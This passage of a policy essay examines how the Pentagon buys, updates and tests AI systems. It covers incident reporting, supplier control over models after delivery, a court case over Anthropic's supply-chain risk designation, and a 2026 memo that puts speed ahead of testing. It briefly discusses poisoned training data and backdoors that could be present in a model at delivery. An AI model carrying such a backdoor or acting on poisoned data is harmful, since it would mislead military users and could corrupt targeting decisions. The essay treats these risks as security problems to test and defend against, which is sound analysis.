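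Incident reporting could give investigators a record of earlier cases, which is what they lack most. The House proposal sensibly covers both failures and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so staff would not have to settle the cause before reporting. It also includes events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it protects people who report in good faith. If a problem were serious enough to need a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before units went on using the system. Such a rule might have made the army fix the Patriot's known misclassifications before the war.

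Reporting has limits too, because it misses failures that nobody notices, such as the drones missing a launcher. To work out a failure rate, the department would also have to record how often people used each system.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats. This could help an agency that finds a poisoned batch of data warn others that bought from the same supplier.

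Training officials seems worthwhile, but the evidence for it is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that experience with AI helps, but they did not train anyone and then measure an improvement. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that officials are wrong to think training can solve the security problem, because people become less careful over years of routinely using convenient tools. His main concern is that staff will reveal secrets, but they can also lose the habit of checking a model's answers. Training should at least cover which checks their software does not perform, a point that may have mattered at Minab.

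### Who can change a model after delivery

A supplier's influence over a model depends on where the model runs. If the Pentagon uses a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change the model's parameters or instructions at any time. If the Pentagon holds a copy on a closed network, the supplier can change it only by getting access to that network or persuading the Pentagon to install an update. The Pentagon can also compare the copy's fingerprint with that of the version it approved. These safeguards do not remove a backdoor that was already in the model when it was delivered.

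The question reached the courts in 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the appeals court ruled by two votes to one on 25 September and that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

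Any supplier that sends updates could in principle change how a model behaves, so removing Anthropic does not address the risk from other suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, and argues that such outsourcing discourages the military from building the expertise to understand the risks. Checking every supplier's updates before they go live would address the risk of such changes, but it takes time.

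### Speed or assurance

The Pentagon wants updates much faster. In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", roughly the risk that models do not do what their users intend. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. On its face, that power could extend to Directive 3000.09, a department policy, but not to the testing standards Congress wrote into the 2026 act.

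The memo's position on testing is ambiguous. It calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification and several other activities, which could mean removing whatever slows testers down or treating testing itself as something that slows everyone else. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, defence secretary Pete Hegseth used similar wording and said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The department's actions are clearer, since it is also cutting the independent office that oversees weapons tests.

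The best argument for speed is that delay also does harm. Soldiers with an old model may miss launchers that a newer one would find, and an enemy that updates faster can adapt to every weakness. Quick updates can also make a force safer, because an army that can replace a model in days can remove a poisoned one just as fast. The memo calls for systems built from parts that other companies can replace, and for operators to try new tools in the field and report problems within days. Field trials can show how a tool handles snow, mud and unfamiliar vehicles that a laboratory test leaves out.

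Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department's strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. This is somewhat unfair, because the memo also calls for measures of each system's effect on its mission. But it requires monthly reports on speed of deployment and sets no comparable target for error rates, so a programme manager would conclude that speed matters more. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to write safety, ethical and legal protections into the 2027 act.

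The strongest argument for more assurance is the amount of testing needed. As with a detector's false alarms, it takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000. Finishing within 30 days means testing 100 cases a day, each with an answer that somebody has checked, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. Each new model has to be tested from the start. Newer models also don't correct old records, so a 30-day update would not have fixed the database entry at Minab.

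Some people are trying to reconcile the two. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy engineering officer for programme managers working under the new mandate, proposes making attacks on models part of operational testing. The House subcommittee's plan adopts the 30-day goal but also requires security tests and compliance with existing testing rules. The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on an alternative testing route for some programmes, the availability of the testing office's annual reports, and a trial of automated data security for AI.

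Thirty days seems reasonable for a tool that drafts logistics summaries, if people can still check its work. It is much harder to defend for software that builds target lists, where users may discover an error only after the strike. The department could set different deadlines for the two, and keep the previous model running beside the new one until it has compared their answers on the same pictures. The argument that fast updates make a force safer depends on somebody quickly noticing that a model has gone wrong. That is largely the testers' job, so cutting their numbers weakens the argument.
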